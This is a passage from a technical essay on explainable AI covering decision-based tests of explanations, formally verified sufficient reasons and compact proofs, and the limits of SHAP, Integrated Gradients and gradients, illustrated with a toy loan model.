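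Other recent results are less encouraging. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were 82.5 per cent accurate on their own, 87.7 per cent with an AI prediction and 88.5 per cent with a heat map as well, but the gain from adding the heat map was not significant. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people solving logic puzzles became more accurate when they saw the AI's answer. The explanation that followed made them more confident but no more accurate.

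### When a false explanation helps

If an explanation is whatever improves decisions, a false one can qualify. Suppose another loan officer distrusts the model and refuses a quarter of its approvals at random. He is right about 63 of the 100 applications. The bank then prints "approved for a reliable address" on every file, although the model doesn't use addresses. Reassured, he confirms every approval and is right about 76. The false explanation has raised his score by 13 points, more than the 6 points his colleague gained from the true explanation.

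Something similar may have happened in the experiment on fake hotel reviews. Some participants saw words highlighted at random, which gave them no information about the model. According to Guo and colleagues, their accuracy rose by 7 points, compared with 10 for genuine highlights, and the confidence intervals overlap considerably. The reanalysis doesn't establish why random highlights helped, but they may have made people trust the model more or read more carefully. The radiologists didn't seem to need true explanations either. When GPT-4 reached the right diagnosis through incorrect reasoning, they followed it 94.0 per cent of the time.

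Jessica Hullman, one of the three researchers behind the decision-theoretic framework, had raised this worry in a 2023 blog post. She granted that explanations might have some value if they improved decisions "regardless of how meaningless" they were, but called this "shaky footing" for a research programme.

Defenders of the practical view can reply that a fair test must include cases where the model is wrong, because a persuasive but false explanation does harm in those cases. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* discusses this problem under the name "white box paradox". A fair test does need such cases, but including them isn't enough if researchers report only an average. The distrustful officer's 100 files included 24 bad approvals, and the false explanation still gave better results overall because the model was right about the other 76.

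The used-car experiment has the same problem. Seeing the AI's separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications made people follow correct advice more often (74.7 per cent instead of 69.8) and override wrong advice less often (35.8 per cent instead of 41.9). Because the AI was usually right, average accuracy went up by about 2 points, though this wasn't statistically significant. If people reacted in the same way to a worse AI, the display would lower their accuracy if the AI was right less than about 55 per cent of the time.

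A true statement can also persuade people for bad reasons. That display was accurate, and the two assessments did agree when the effect appeared. But the researchers had chosen the listings so that the AI was right 75 per cent of the time whether or not its assessments agreed, so agreement was no evidence that the advice was correct.

A better test reports separately how people treat good advice and bad.

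| Loan officer | Right decisions, of 100 | Good approvals confirmed, of 76 | Bad approvals refused, of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy, no explanation | 76 | 76 | 0 |
| Busy, true explanation | 82 | 74 | 8 |
| Distrustful, no explanation | 63 | 57 | 6 |
| Distrustful, false explanation | 76 | 76 | 0 |
| Ideal reasoner with the files | 88 | 72 | 16 |

The false explanation now looks much worse, since it stopped the distrustful officer from refusing any bad approvals. But nobody should be expected to refuse all 24. Even the ideal reasoner confirms 8 loans that end in default, because nothing in their files distinguishes them from good ones. Hullman makes this point about research on "overreliance", which often counts following wrong advice as an error even when following it was the best choice at the time. Researchers should therefore compare people's decisions with the best ones the available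 information allowed, as the decision-theoretic framework does.

This version of the reply solves the problem of mere persuasion, but it doesn't ensure that an explanation is true of the model. Suppose a software fault makes the bank print "approved for address" only when the guarantee has expired. Officers would soon notice that these approvals tend to go wrong and start refusing the loans. They would then make the same 88 correct decisions as the ideal reasoner, and the label would pass any test of how well they decide about loans. The label would still be false, and an engineer who believed it would waste time looking for the influence of addresses in a model that doesn't use them.

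The framework can detect this fault only if someone chooses a task in which the unknown state is the model's own decision rule. An explanation then has value only if it helps people discover that rule, which brings the practical view close to Ross and colleagues' demand for reliable information. A bank that tested the label only on its loan officers would have no reason to suspect a fault.

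## Partial explanations that are proved correct

The bank could have exposed the false "approved for address" label by testing the model instead of its loan officers. If an address were enough for approval, the model would approve everyone who lived there, whatever their guarantor, income or debt. The same kind of test can prove that a partial explanation is true.

### What a sufficient reason guarantees

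Let x be an applicant, f(x) the model's decision, and Ω the set of inputs under consideration. A set of features A is a sufficient reason for the decision if it meets this condition:

for every x′ in Ω, if x′ᵢ = xᵢ for every feature i in A, then f(x′) = f(x).

In other words, as long as the features in A keep their values, changing the other features cannot change the decision. Ω can contain every possible input, or only those within some distance of x, such as inputs in which no feature differs from its value in x by more than ε. Many papers call a sufficient reason an "abductive explanation".

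"A guarantor is enough for approval" is a sufficient reason over all eight inputs to the loan model, so Rudin's argument that simpler explanations must be wrong somewhere does not apply to it.

A sufficient reason also rules out hidden influences. *VERIX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) describes a hypothetical dermatology model whose explanation mentions only a patient's skin lesions, although patients with similar lesions but different skin tones get different diagnoses. The lesions can't be a sufficient reason, because changing the skin tone alone can change the diagnosis. An attempt to prove that they are sufficient would fail, which would reveal the bias.

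The set of all features is always a sufficient reason, but a useless one. Researchers therefore look for a minimal set, from which they can't remove any feature without losing the guarantee. A simple algorithm finds one:

1. Fix every feature at the applicant's value.
2. Free one feature, in addition to any already free, and run a verifier, a program that tries to prove that the decision can't change.
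3. If the decision can change, fix the feature again and keep it in the explanation. If it can't, leave the feature free.
4. Continue until every feature has had one turn.

One pass is enough because later checks free more features, so a feature that had to stay fixed when it was checked would still have to stay fixed at the end.

Suppose an applicant has a guarantor, a high income and high debt (G = 1, I = 1, D = 0). If G varies, the model rejects the version without a guarantor, so the algorithm keeps G. If I varies while G and D stay fixed, the model approves either way, so I is free. If D varies too, the model still approves all four combinations, so D is also free, and the three checks leave {G}.

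Each feature in the explanation comes with an input that shows why the feature is included. For G, that input is the same applicant without a guarantor. Wu, Wu and Barrett point out that these inputs are counterfactual explanations, which the algorithm produces without extra computation.

### Two correct explanations of one decision

When an applicant has all three advantages and the algorithm starts with G, it frees G, because high income and low debt are enough without a guarantor. It then has to keep I and D, since a change in either could now lead to a rejection. The result is {I, D}. If the algorithm starts with I or D instead, the result is {G}.

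Both explanations are correct and minimal, even though they share no features. The decision had two sufficient reasons, and the order of the checks determined which one the algorithm found. The explanations therefore don't conflict, whereas when two attribution methods disagree about which feature mattered most, at least one may be misleading.

The choice can still matter to the applicant. If the bank tells her only about {I, D}, she may fear that it would refuse her after a pay cut, although her guarantor would still secure the loan. If she knows both reasons, she can work out that she would be refused only if she lost the guarantor and one of the other two advantages. In *No silver bullet*, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023) describe the general result that the minimal sets of features that could change a decision are exactly the minimal sets containing at least one feature from every minimal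 sufficient reason. Here they are {G, I} and {G, D}. A large model may have far too many sufficient reasons to list, so its users will usually see just one.

### From eight inputs to images

The bank can run its model on all eight inputs, but nobody can try every version of an image. Wu, Wu and Barrett's system, VeriX, used a verifier called Marabou, which uses mathematics to check infinitely many inputs at once. They tested VeriX on small networks that classify handwritten digits and traffic signs. For digits, they let each pixel outside the explanation vary by up to 5 per cent of its range. The average explanation contained 181 of the 784 pixels and took 175 seconds to compute. For traffic signs, where those pixels could vary by only 0.5 per cent, the averages were 357 pixels and 854 seconds.

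The order in which VeriX checked pixels had a large effect on the size of its explanations. VeriX first measured how much altering each pixel changed the network's confidence, then tried to free the least influential pixels first. Explanations of a digit averaged 181 pixels with this order and 294 with a random one.

Some of the explanations were surprising. For a handwritten 2, the explanation included dark background pixels as well as the white stroke, because white pixels in those places could have turned the digit into a 0 or a 3. A person asked to mark the important parts of the image would probably have marked only the stroke.

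VeriX needs one check per pixel, and each check can be very slow. For networks built from piecewise-linear parts, a common design, each check has to solve an NP-complete problem, which no known method solves quickly in every case. A faster verifier may fail to prove that the decision can't change, even when this is true. VeriX then keeps the pixel in the explanation, which makes the explanation longer but still correct.

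Suppose the bank's verifier can't determine whether income affects the decision for the applicant with a guarantor, a high income and high debt. The algorithm therefore keeps income in the explanation, and the bank reports that a guarantor and a high income are enough for approval. That explanation is still correct, but it covers two of the eight inputs instead of four.

With a weaker verifier, VeriX's average explanation of a digit grew from 181 pixels to 331, while the time to compute it fell from 175 seconds to 106. For traffic signs, the explanations grew by only 28 pixels but took no less time.

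*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) sped up the process by freeing many features at once. Checking each feature separately isn't enough to show that they can safely be freed together. For the applicant with all three advantages, either the guarantor or income can vary alone, but if both vary, the model may reject her.

FAME avoids this mistake by adding up worst cases. It computes an upper bound bᵢ on how far each rival class i is ahead of the predicted class on the original image. This number is negative if the prediction is secure. It also computes cᵢⱼ, the most that freeing feature j could help class i. FAME can free a whole set of features B if

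bᵢ + Σ_{j in B} cᵢⱼ ≤ 0 for every rival class i.

In one of the paper's examples, two rival classes trail the predicted class by 10 and 20 points. Freeing the first feature could give them 2 and 8 points, the second 7 and 4, and the third 3 and 3. FAME can free the first and third together, because the rivals gain at most 5 and 11. If it also freed the second, the first rival could gain 12 points and overtake the predicted class, so the second feature stays fixed. FAME then recalculates the bounds and can often free more features.

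Boumazouza and colleagues compared FAME with VeriX+, an improved version of VeriX, on four small networks:

| Network | VeriX+, features kept | VeriX+, seconds | FAME, features kept | FAME, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 | 13.9 | 225 | 8.8 |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 | 56.7 | 122 | 5.6 |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 | 56.2 | 333 | 5.3 |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 | 185.0 | 322 | 7.4 |

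The FAME paper describes its explanations as consistently smaller, but those for the fully connected traffic-sign network were slightly larger. FAME doesn't guarantee a truly minimal set, because its bounds are loose. An exact verifier can trim the result afterwards. For the convolutional digit network, this cut the average from 122 pixels to 114 but raised the total time to 34 seconds.

The largest network tested was ResNet-2B, which has two residual blocks and classifies 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs. Exact methods ran out of time or memory on it, while FAME's main search took about 32 minutes per image on a powerful graphics processor. The paper gives two averages for the number of pixels FAME freed, 476 after the main search and 241 for the full procedure, and doesn't reconcile them. The explanations kept about 550 or 780 of the 1,024 pixels, depending on which average is right.

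### Anchors as the statistical relative

The anchors that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin proposed are similar to sufficient reasons, but they allow exceptions. If the eight loan inputs are equally common, three possible rules for approval have the following coverage and precision (how often a rule is right where it applies):

| Condition | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantor | 4 of 8 | 4 of 4 |
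| High income and low debt | 2 of 8 | 2 of 2 |
| High income | 4 of 8 | 3 of 4 |

The first two are sufficient reasons. One argument for giving the first explanation to an applicant with all three advantages is that it has greater coverage, meaning it applies to more people.

The third isn't a sufficient reason, but it could qualify as an anchor. Suppose only 4 per cent of the bank's high-income applicants have neither a guarantor nor low debt. The rule "high income leads to approval" then has a precision of 96 per cent. That figure would change with the mix of applicants, whereas a sufficient reason is guaranteed to hold for all inputs.

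Anchors take much less computation, because the method only runs the model on a sample of altered inputs. In Wu, Wu and Barrett's comparison, an anchor for a digit took 13 seconds to compute and contained 495 pixels on average. They also tested 100 anchors for digits and 100 for traffic signs by combining the pixels in each anchor with other images. The prediction stayed the same across ten other images for 85 of the digit anchors and 72 of the sign anchors. Across 1,000 images, it stayed the same for 37 of the digit anchors and 15 of the sign anchors.

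This test is strict. A rule with a precision of 95 per cent has only about a 60 per cent chance of passing ten random checks, and almost no chance of passing 1,000. Given those odds, the anchors did rather well. Replacing the background is also a much larger change than the 5 per cent covered by VeriX's guarantee for digits, so the comparison doesn't show that VeriX's explanations would have passed the same test.

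A rule that is right 95 per cent of the time may be good enough for routine use. A proof matters more if someone might look for the exceptions, as a fraudulent loan applicant would.

### Compact proofs

A sufficient reason concerns inputs and outputs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) instead use partial knowledge of a network's internal parts to prove a lower bound on its accuracy, assuming the worst about everything they don't understand.

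Suppose the bank's written policy is to approve applicants who satisfy "G or (I and D)", and an engineer wants to know how often a new network follows it. She has proved only that the network approves everyone with a guarantor. If she assumes that it is wrong on the rest, she can guarantee that it is right on at least four of the eight inputs, or 50 per cent. If she then proves that it also approves applicants with high income and low debt, the guarantee rises to five of the eight. Both bounds are true even if the network is right on every input.

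Gross and colleagues applied this idea to 151 small transformers, the type of network used in language models, each with a single attention layer. Each network had to return the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The networks gave far more attention to larger numbers and copied the number that received the most. The researchers could have tested every sequence of four numbers, but they wanted proofs that took much less computation.

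| Method of proof | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Use the separate paths through the network | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use much more of the mechanism | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of combining parts | 2 million | 34.9% |

The shorter proofs give looser bounds because they simplify the network more, and the simplifications aren't perfectly accurate. But among proofs of the same length, Gross and colleagues found that the bound was tighter when the simplified account was closer to the real network. Researchers can therefore grade a partial explanation by how tight a bound it lets them prove and how long the proof is. Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard the method as a test for any causal-mechanistic explanation, however researchers found it.

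An incorrect explanation can't produce a false bound, because the proof also limits how far the real network can differ from the explanation. For example, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, and find how far its correct answer is ahead of the alternatives. They then calculate an upper limit on the difference between the idealised and real networks. If the lead is larger than that limit, the real network must also give the correct answer.

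Researchers trained 100 networks to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Proofs based on their explanation guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of the networks, and took about a third as long as running every input. For roughly half of the networks, the proofs guaranteed nothing. When the researchers inspected these networks, they found that many didn't fit the explanation, so the failed proofs had revealed a gap in their understanding.

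Partial knowledge doesn't always improve the bound, however. An earlier explanation of the same kind of network correctly described patterns in individual neurons, but it gave a bound of 0 per cent for all 100 networks because it left too much open about how the neurons worked together to rule out complete failure. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues say that a poor bound is therefore not strong evidence against an explanation, although a tight bound is strong evidence for one.

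Wu, Jaburi and colleagues also compared proofs with interventions on the network. Supporters of the earlier explanation had tested it with interventions and got encouraging results. When Wu's team repeated the tests on a network for which the explanation couldn't be right, the results also favored it, so passing those tests was clearly weaker evidence than a proof.

### Guarantees over the wrong inputs

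How useful a proof is depends on the set of inputs it covers. For one handwritten 0, Wu, Wu and Barrett found that no change of up to 1 per cent per pixel could alter the prediction. Every pixel therefore counted as irrelevant, and the explanation was empty. When they raised this limit, called ε, more pixels had to stay fixed. They suggest showing users how the explanation changes with ε and letting them choose a value. This is open about the effect of ε, but the choice is difficult.

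Even a non-empty explanation of an image can have very little practical coverage. VeriX's typical guarantee for a digit covers another image only if that image matches the original exactly at about 181 pixels and is within 5 per cent of it everywhere else. Infinitely many inputs meet this condition, but nearly all are faint alterations of the original, and probably no other digit in the collection is among them.

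A guarantee over every possible input can instead make a true explanation longer than the applicant needs, because it also covers inputs that never occur. If every real applicant with low debt also had a high income, low debt alone would be enough for approval in practice, but a proof over all eight inputs would still require both low debt and high income.

Even a correct explanation can be too long to be useful. A person can look at 181 highlighted pixels and get some idea of what mattered, but can't use them as a rule to predict the network's next decision. She learns little more from an explanation that keeps 780 of 1,024 pixels than from the original image.

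### Redundancy in readable models

Verification is much easier with readable models, but it is still necessary. Suppose the bank draws its loan rule as a decision tree that checks income, then debt where relevant, then whether there is a guarantor. For an applicant with a high income, high debt and a guarantor, the path through the tree includes all three facts. Only the guarantor is needed for the decision, but someone reading the path could easily think that the high income helped.

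Marques-Silva and Ignatiev found the same problem in trees trained on real data. On the worst dataset for one training tool, about 60 per cent of the conditions on a path were redundant on average. In a published tree for diagnosing coronary artery disease, at least 10 of the 19 conditions on one path were redundant.

The full path through a tree is still a sufficient reason, so redundant conditions make the explanation longer but not false. Ordered lists of if-then rules are riskier. A change in a feature that the deciding rule doesn't mention could trigger an earlier rule and reverse the decision, so a reader who takes the deciding rule's conditions as a complete explanation may be misled.

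Marques-Silva and Ignatiev conclude that even readable models need formal explanations. They call a model comprehensible only if people can find a minimal sufficient reason by inspecting it, which is a demanding standard. Many users would be content with a true explanation that contained a few unnecessary conditions, but there is little reason to leave those conditions in, because removing them took only a fraction of a second per case.

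### What would have to work at scale

Proved explanations are practical for decision trees and possible for small image networks. No result in this section covers a model close to the size of a large language model. Computing time is one obstacle. Another is that a compact proof needs a formal definition of a correct answer, which is easy to write for finding the largest of four numbers but hard for most requests to a chatbot.

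Errors also accumulate. Gross and colleagues could replace one combined matrix in their network with a simple approximation and lose little. But when they approximated each of the four matrices it came from and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, the bound became worthless, even though the network had only one layer. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) continues work on this problem. It works toward compact proofs using crosscoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but have features shared across layers.

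The case for proved explanations would be much stronger if someone proved a short sufficient reason for a large language model's output, stated in words or concepts, over a realistic range of prompts. For compact proofs, the comparable result would be a useful bound for a network with many layers trained on ordinary text. But Gross and colleagues speculate that there may often be no short, human-readable account of why small errors don't build up from layer to layer. If their speculation is right, worst-case proofs could remain useless for large networks even when researchers understand the main mechanism well. Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers might then have to accept arguments about how errors typically combine, which would mean giving up the certainty of a proof.

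## Attributions that add up to the output and can still mislead

Proofs take a lot of computation, and most practitioners use feature attributions instead. Two of the best-known methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, guarantee that their scores add up exactly to the model's output minus a baseline. This guarantee covers only how one output is divided among the features, so it doesn't make the scores a reliable guide to how the model would treat a slightly different input, which is often what people want to know.

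### How the two methods divide an output

SHAP starts from a function v(S), the expected output when only the features in the set S are known. With n features, the score of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain i. The second bracket is the change that learning feature i makes, and the first is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. SHAP has the summation property because, in any single order, the changes start at v(∅), the base value, and end at the model's actual output. Averaging over the orders preserves that total.

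Integrated Gradients follows a different route to the same property. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced it to correct a fault in ordinary gradients. Their example is a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, although x is responsible for the entire rise. Their method picks a baseline input x′, such as a black image, and adds up the slopes along the straight line from x′ to x:

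IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

In the example, x now gets a score of 1. The scores always add up to F(x) − F(x′), because the model's rate of change at each point on the line is the sum of the features' contributions to it.

Both methods are also linear, so if a bank averages the outputs of two models, each feature's score for the combined model is the average of its scores for the two. Integrated Gradients gives a score of zero to any feature the model ignores, and so does SHAP if it fills in the unknown features independently of the known ones. Under that condition, if a model is a sum of separate curves, one per feature, each feature's score is the change in its own curve between the baseline and the input.

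### The scores for one loan applicant

The loan model, "G or (I and D)", approves an applicant with a guarantor, a high income and high debt (G = 1, I = 1, D = 0). If all eight inputs are equally common, the expected output is 5/8 before anything about the applicant is known. Once the guarantor is known, it is 1. If only the high income is known, it is 3/4, since the model approves three of the four high-income inputs. If only the high debt is known, it is 1/2, and also knowing the high income doesn't change it.

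The three facts can become known in six orders, and each order gives its own division of the output.

| Order | Change for G | Change for I | Change for D |
|---|---|---|---|
| G, I, D | +3/8 | 0 | 0 |
| G, D, I | +3/8 | 0 | 0 |
| I, G, D | +1/4 | +1/8 | 0 |
| I, D, G | +1/2 | +1/8 | −1/4 |
| D, G, I | +1/2 | 0 | −1/8 |
| D, I, G | +1/2 | 0 | −1/8 |
| **Average** | **+5/12** | **+1/24** | **−1/12** |

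The averages are the SHAP scores. They add up to 3/8, which is exactly the output of 1 minus the base value of 5/8.

An applicant who reads these attributions may conclude that her debt counted against her and that paying it off would make her approval safer. She may also worry that a pay cut would put it at risk. Both conclusions are false, because her guarantor is sufficient for approval, and changing her debt, her income or both would not change the decision. The negative score for debt comes entirely from the orders in which debt is revealed before the guarantor. High debt does lower the chance of approval at that stage, but the model never makes a decision without information about the guarantor.

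The bank ran the model on all eight inputs to calculate these scores. Four of the runs show that neither income nor debt can matter to this applicant, but the scores don't reflect this because they are averages.

Integrated Gradients can't be applied directly to the loan model, because its yes/no output has no slope. But the smooth formula F = G + (1 − G)·I·D agrees with the model on all eight inputs, and it equals 5/8 when each fact is set to 0.5. With that midpoint as the baseline, Integrated Gradients gives the same three scores: 5/12, 1/24 and −1/12.

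### Why no rule for reading the scores is always safe

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that for many questions no rule for reading the scores works in general, including more cautious rules such as ignoring small scores. The loan example is discrete and shows only one false inference, whereas the theorem concerns models with continuous inputs and covers every possible way of reading the scores.

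They treat the reader's question as a hypothesis test. Suppose an applicant asks whether a small raise would increase her probability of approval. She sees the scores and answers yes or no, perhaps with some randomness. Her sensitivity is the probability that she says yes when a raise would help, and her specificity is the probability that she says no when it wouldn't. Both are worst-case figures, taken over all the models she might be facing. Someone who ignores the scores and says yes with probability p has a sensitivity of p and a specificity of 1 − p, which add up to 1. The theorem is that, for any attribution method with the summation property and linearity,

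sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1,

so in the worst case the scores are no better than guessing.

The result depends on two assumptions. First, the question must concern the model's behaviour in some region around the input, and the baseline must extend outside that region. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to include models that behave alike in one place and differently in another. Bilodeau and colleagues say that neural networks easily satisfy the second assumption.

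Two invented models show why the theorem holds. Both use only income, and both give an approval probability of 0 at the baseline income of £20,000 and 0.5 to an applicant who earns £40,000. In the first model, the probability rises steadily by 0.025 per £1,000. In the second, it climbs to 0.7 at £32,000 and then falls by 0.025 per £1,000. A raise of £2,000 would take the applicant to 0.55 under the first model and 0.45 under the second. Because income is the only feature, the summation property makes its score 0.5 in both models. The applicant therefore can't tell from the score whether a raise would help. She has to give the same answer for both models, so any gain in sensitivity comes with an equal loss in specificity.

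By linearity, the same holds for many features. If a model adds up a separate curve for each feature, we can leave each curve unchanged near the applicant and bend it further away until the feature's score takes any value we choose. Two models can therefore behave in opposite ways near the applicant and still have identical scores.

The same argument shows that the theorem doesn't cover linear models, whose slopes are constant. As Lundberg and Lee note, if the features are independent, SHAP gives each feature of a linear model its weight multiplied by the difference between its value and its average. Anyone who knows the averages can recover the weight of any feature whose value isn't average, and then predict how changing that feature would affect the output.

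### Trained networks and direct queries

A worst-case theorem might be true only because of strange models that nobody would train, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on practical tasks such as recourse (finding a change that would improve someone's result) and detecting spurious features (ones a model shouldn't be using). SHAP and Integrated Gradients often did little better than guessing. These results suggest that the theorem is relevant to models people do train. They don't show that attributions fail for every trained network, and they depend on how large a change the question is about.

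They propose a much simpler alternative, which is to decide exactly what the question is and then run the model on inputs chosen to answer it. For the loan applicant, three extra runs are enough: one with a different income, one with a different debt level, and one with both changed.

When features are continuous, someone has to sample the possible changes. Suppose the bank wants to know whether any change in income and debt within a certain range would reverse a decision. If at least 5 per cent of the changes in that range would reverse it, 59 random tries have a better than 95 per cent chance of finding one. If only 1 per cent would, the bank needs 299 tries for the same chance. The extra tries take little computation with a small network but can take a lot with a very large one.

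The applicant also usually can't query the bank's model. Attributions may still help someone who doesn't know which features to vary choose what to test. The theorem gives no reason to avoid using them this way, as long as the person then runs the test.

### What a gradient can promise

An input gradient describes less than SHAP scores do, since it covers only tiny changes at one input and isn't meant to account for the output's size. For the applicant with a guarantor, a high income and high debt, the smooth loan formula has a slope of 1 for the guarantor and 0 for both income and debt. Here the gradient doesn't suggest either of the false conclusions that could be drawn from the SHAP scores.

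The gradient does worse for an applicant with all three advantages, for whom every slope is zero. If the values of G and I both drop by 0.01, the output falls by only 0.0001, so the gradient is almost exactly right. But if both drop by 0.5, the output falls to 0.75, and if she loses the guarantor and the high income, it falls to 0 and the bank refuses her. SHAP gives positive scores to all three facts (5/24 for the guarantor and 1/12 for each of the others), which is a better hint that losing these advantages could lower the output.

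Bilodeau and colleagues prove a general version of this contrast. A gradient correctly identifies a model's response to a small enough change in the input. But for a change of any fixed size, a rich class of models includes some that have the same gradient at the input but diverge a short distance away, so the gradient is again no better than guessing. A user can't tell from the gradient alone how small the change must be.

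Extra information about the model can settle that. In the smooth income model used earlier, which gives a probability of 0.5 at £30,000, the slope changes by at most about 0.024 for each extra £1,000 of income. If the bank published that limit, anyone could calculate that the gradient's prediction is off by at most 0.012 for a raise of £1,000 and 0.048 for £2,000. For a raise of £10,000, the possible error is 1.2, larger than the whole range of probabilities, so she would know not to use the gradient there.

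Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, develop this idea into a theory. They take all the models that give the observed prediction and keep those that would also produce the observed explanation. They call the explanation informative if the remaining set is less complex, which roughly means its members are less able to fit random labels. By this measure, SHAP is uninformative if the model could be any decision tree, but informative if the tree is known to be shallow. Gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, but informative if its slopes and curvature are known to be low. An explanation can also become informative if its provider guarantees that it holds throughout a region around the input.

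Günther and colleagues call current local explanations "meaningless" without such assurances, and doubt that these methods could satisfy the right to an explanation in the European Union's AI Act. "Meaningless" is too strong, because a gradient of 0.125 is true information about the decision rule. It rules out every model with a different slope at that applicant, even if the remaining models could give any output £10,000 away. It would also count as an explanation under Ross and colleagues' definition. Günther and colleagues do establish that a reader can learn very little from it about the rest of the model unless someone also states how far it extends.

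### Compared with what?

The summation property makes every score relative to a baseline, and the choice of baseline can reverse the ranking of the features. Jia, Saowakon and colleagues (2023), in *Sound Explanation for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, proved that no attribution method can have all of these properties:

- specificity, meaning that a feature the model doesn't use gets zero
- additivity, meaning that the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores
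- the summation property
- baseline invariance, meaning that two baselines with the same output give the same ranking of features

Their proof needs only the function F = x₁ − x₂ and the input (1, 0), where F is 1. F is 0 at the baselines (−1, −1) and (1, 1). From the first baseline, x₁ rises by 2 and x₂ rises by 1, so the scores have to be 2 and −1. From the second, x₁ doesn't change and x₂ falls by 1, so the scores have to be 0 and 1. Both pairs add up to 1, but x₁ ranks first in one and last in the other.

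Jia and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop explaining black boxes with attribution scores. They prefer "sound" explanations, which present understandable information that is enough to determine the output. In one application, they cut the inputs of a pancreatic cancer model from 5,427 features to 83, and its AUC (a measure of how well it separates patients who develop the cancer from those who don't) fell only from 0.834 to 0.826. Clinicians can know that the smaller model uses nothing outside the list of 83 features. But the list is the same for every patient and doesn't show how the features combine, so it would be of limited use to a doctor asking about one surprising result.

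A defender of attributions can simply give up baseline invariance. If the scores describe a difference between two cases, it seems reasonable for them to change when one of the cases does. The applicant with a guarantor, a high income and high debt gets quite different SHAP scores from different comparisons:

| Baseline | G | I | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all eight inputs | +5/12 | +1/24 | −1/12 | 3/8 |
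| No guarantor, low income, high debt | +1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| No guarantor, high income, low debt | +1/2 | 0 | −1/2 | 0 |

The middle row correctly explains why the model approved her and rejected a neighbour with none of her advantages. The bottom row compares her with someone else the model approved, and her debt gets a large negative score because the model would have rejected her for it without the guarantor. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) makes the comparison part of the method by dividing up the change between an input and a counterfactual version of it. It also lets researchers compare how different attribution rules divide the same change.

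SHAP also requires a choice about how to fill in the features that aren't yet known. Lundberg and Lee's definition averages over inputs that share the known features' values. Their practical approximations often assume that the features are independent, and so draw the missing values from the whole dataset. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that the two approaches agree only when the features are independent. Suppose a model approves everyone with a high income, half the applicants have one, and exactly those applicants own a house. Under the original definition, a successful applicant gets 1/4 for income and 1/4 for the house, which the model doesn't use. If the features are treated as independent, income gets 1/2 and the house gets 0. Anyone checking whether a model uses a forbidden feature needs the second version, but a chart of SHAP scores doesn't show which version was used.

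Readers can also mistake an attribution for a fact about the world. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reports that SHAP, Integrated Gradients and several other methods give importance to "suppressor" variables, which have no statistical association with the quantity the model predicts. For instance, x₁ might be a blood measurement distorted by a faulty machine and x₂ a record of the distortion. The formula x₁ − x₂ removes the distortion, although x₂ alone is unrelated to the patient's health. A non-zero score for x₂ correctly describes the model, but a doctor would be wrong to infer from it that x₂ is connected with the disease.

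### What the scores do measure

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) is more critical of SHAP. It describes a small decision tree with three features in which fixing the first at its current value guarantees the prediction, so the other two are irrelevant. Yet the exact SHAP scores are 0 for the first feature, about 0.08 for the second and −0.5 for the third, which gives an irrelevant feature the largest score in magnitude. The first feature scores 0 because revealing its value lowers the expected output in some feature orders and raises it in others, and the changes cancel exactly.

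Létoffé and colleagues blame the function v(S), not the Shapley formula that averages its changes. They propose replacing the expected output with a function based on whether the features in S guarantee the prediction. In the simplest version, v(S) is 1 if S is a sufficient reason and 0 if it isn't. For the loan applicant with a guarantor, a high income and high debt, this gives the guarantor 1 and the other two facts 0. For the applicant with all three advantages, it gives the guarantor 2/3 and each of the others 1/6. These scores still add up, and they are closer to what most readers mean by "importance". However, calculating them requires establishing which sets are sufficient, which can be slow for a large network.

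Whether the original scores are wrong depends on what a user expected of them. Lundberg and Lee present SHAP as an account of the steps from the base value to the output, and a zero can be the correct average of those steps. They don't claim that a feature with a zero score is irrelevant to the decision. The criticism is fair to the extent that people reasonably assume this when they see a chart labelled "feature importance".

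| Method | What it reliably measures | What doesn't follow |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | The average effect on the expected output of learning a feature, for a stated baseline | That changing the feature would change the decision |
| Integrated Gradients | A feature's share of the change along a straight line from the baseline | How the model responds near the input |
| Input gradient | The response to very small changes at the input | The response to larger changes |
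| Repeated queries | How often changes from a chosen range alter the output | What happens outside that range |

SHAP and Integrated Gradients are most useful for explaining the size of an output. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of insurance premiums. If a customer pays £600 and the baseline customer pays £400, a set of scores can divide the extra £200 among her age, her car and her address, and she can check that the scores add up to £200. She would need a second quote from the insurer to find out whether a smaller car would lower her premium, because the scores only divide up the existing difference.

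## When a language model's own account of its reasoning can be relied on

No formula determines what a language model includes or leaves out when it writes out its reasons for an answer, so a reader can't find out what the text measures the way they can with a SHAP score. Many researchers still treat such text as an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought also regarded it as a way to make models interpretable.

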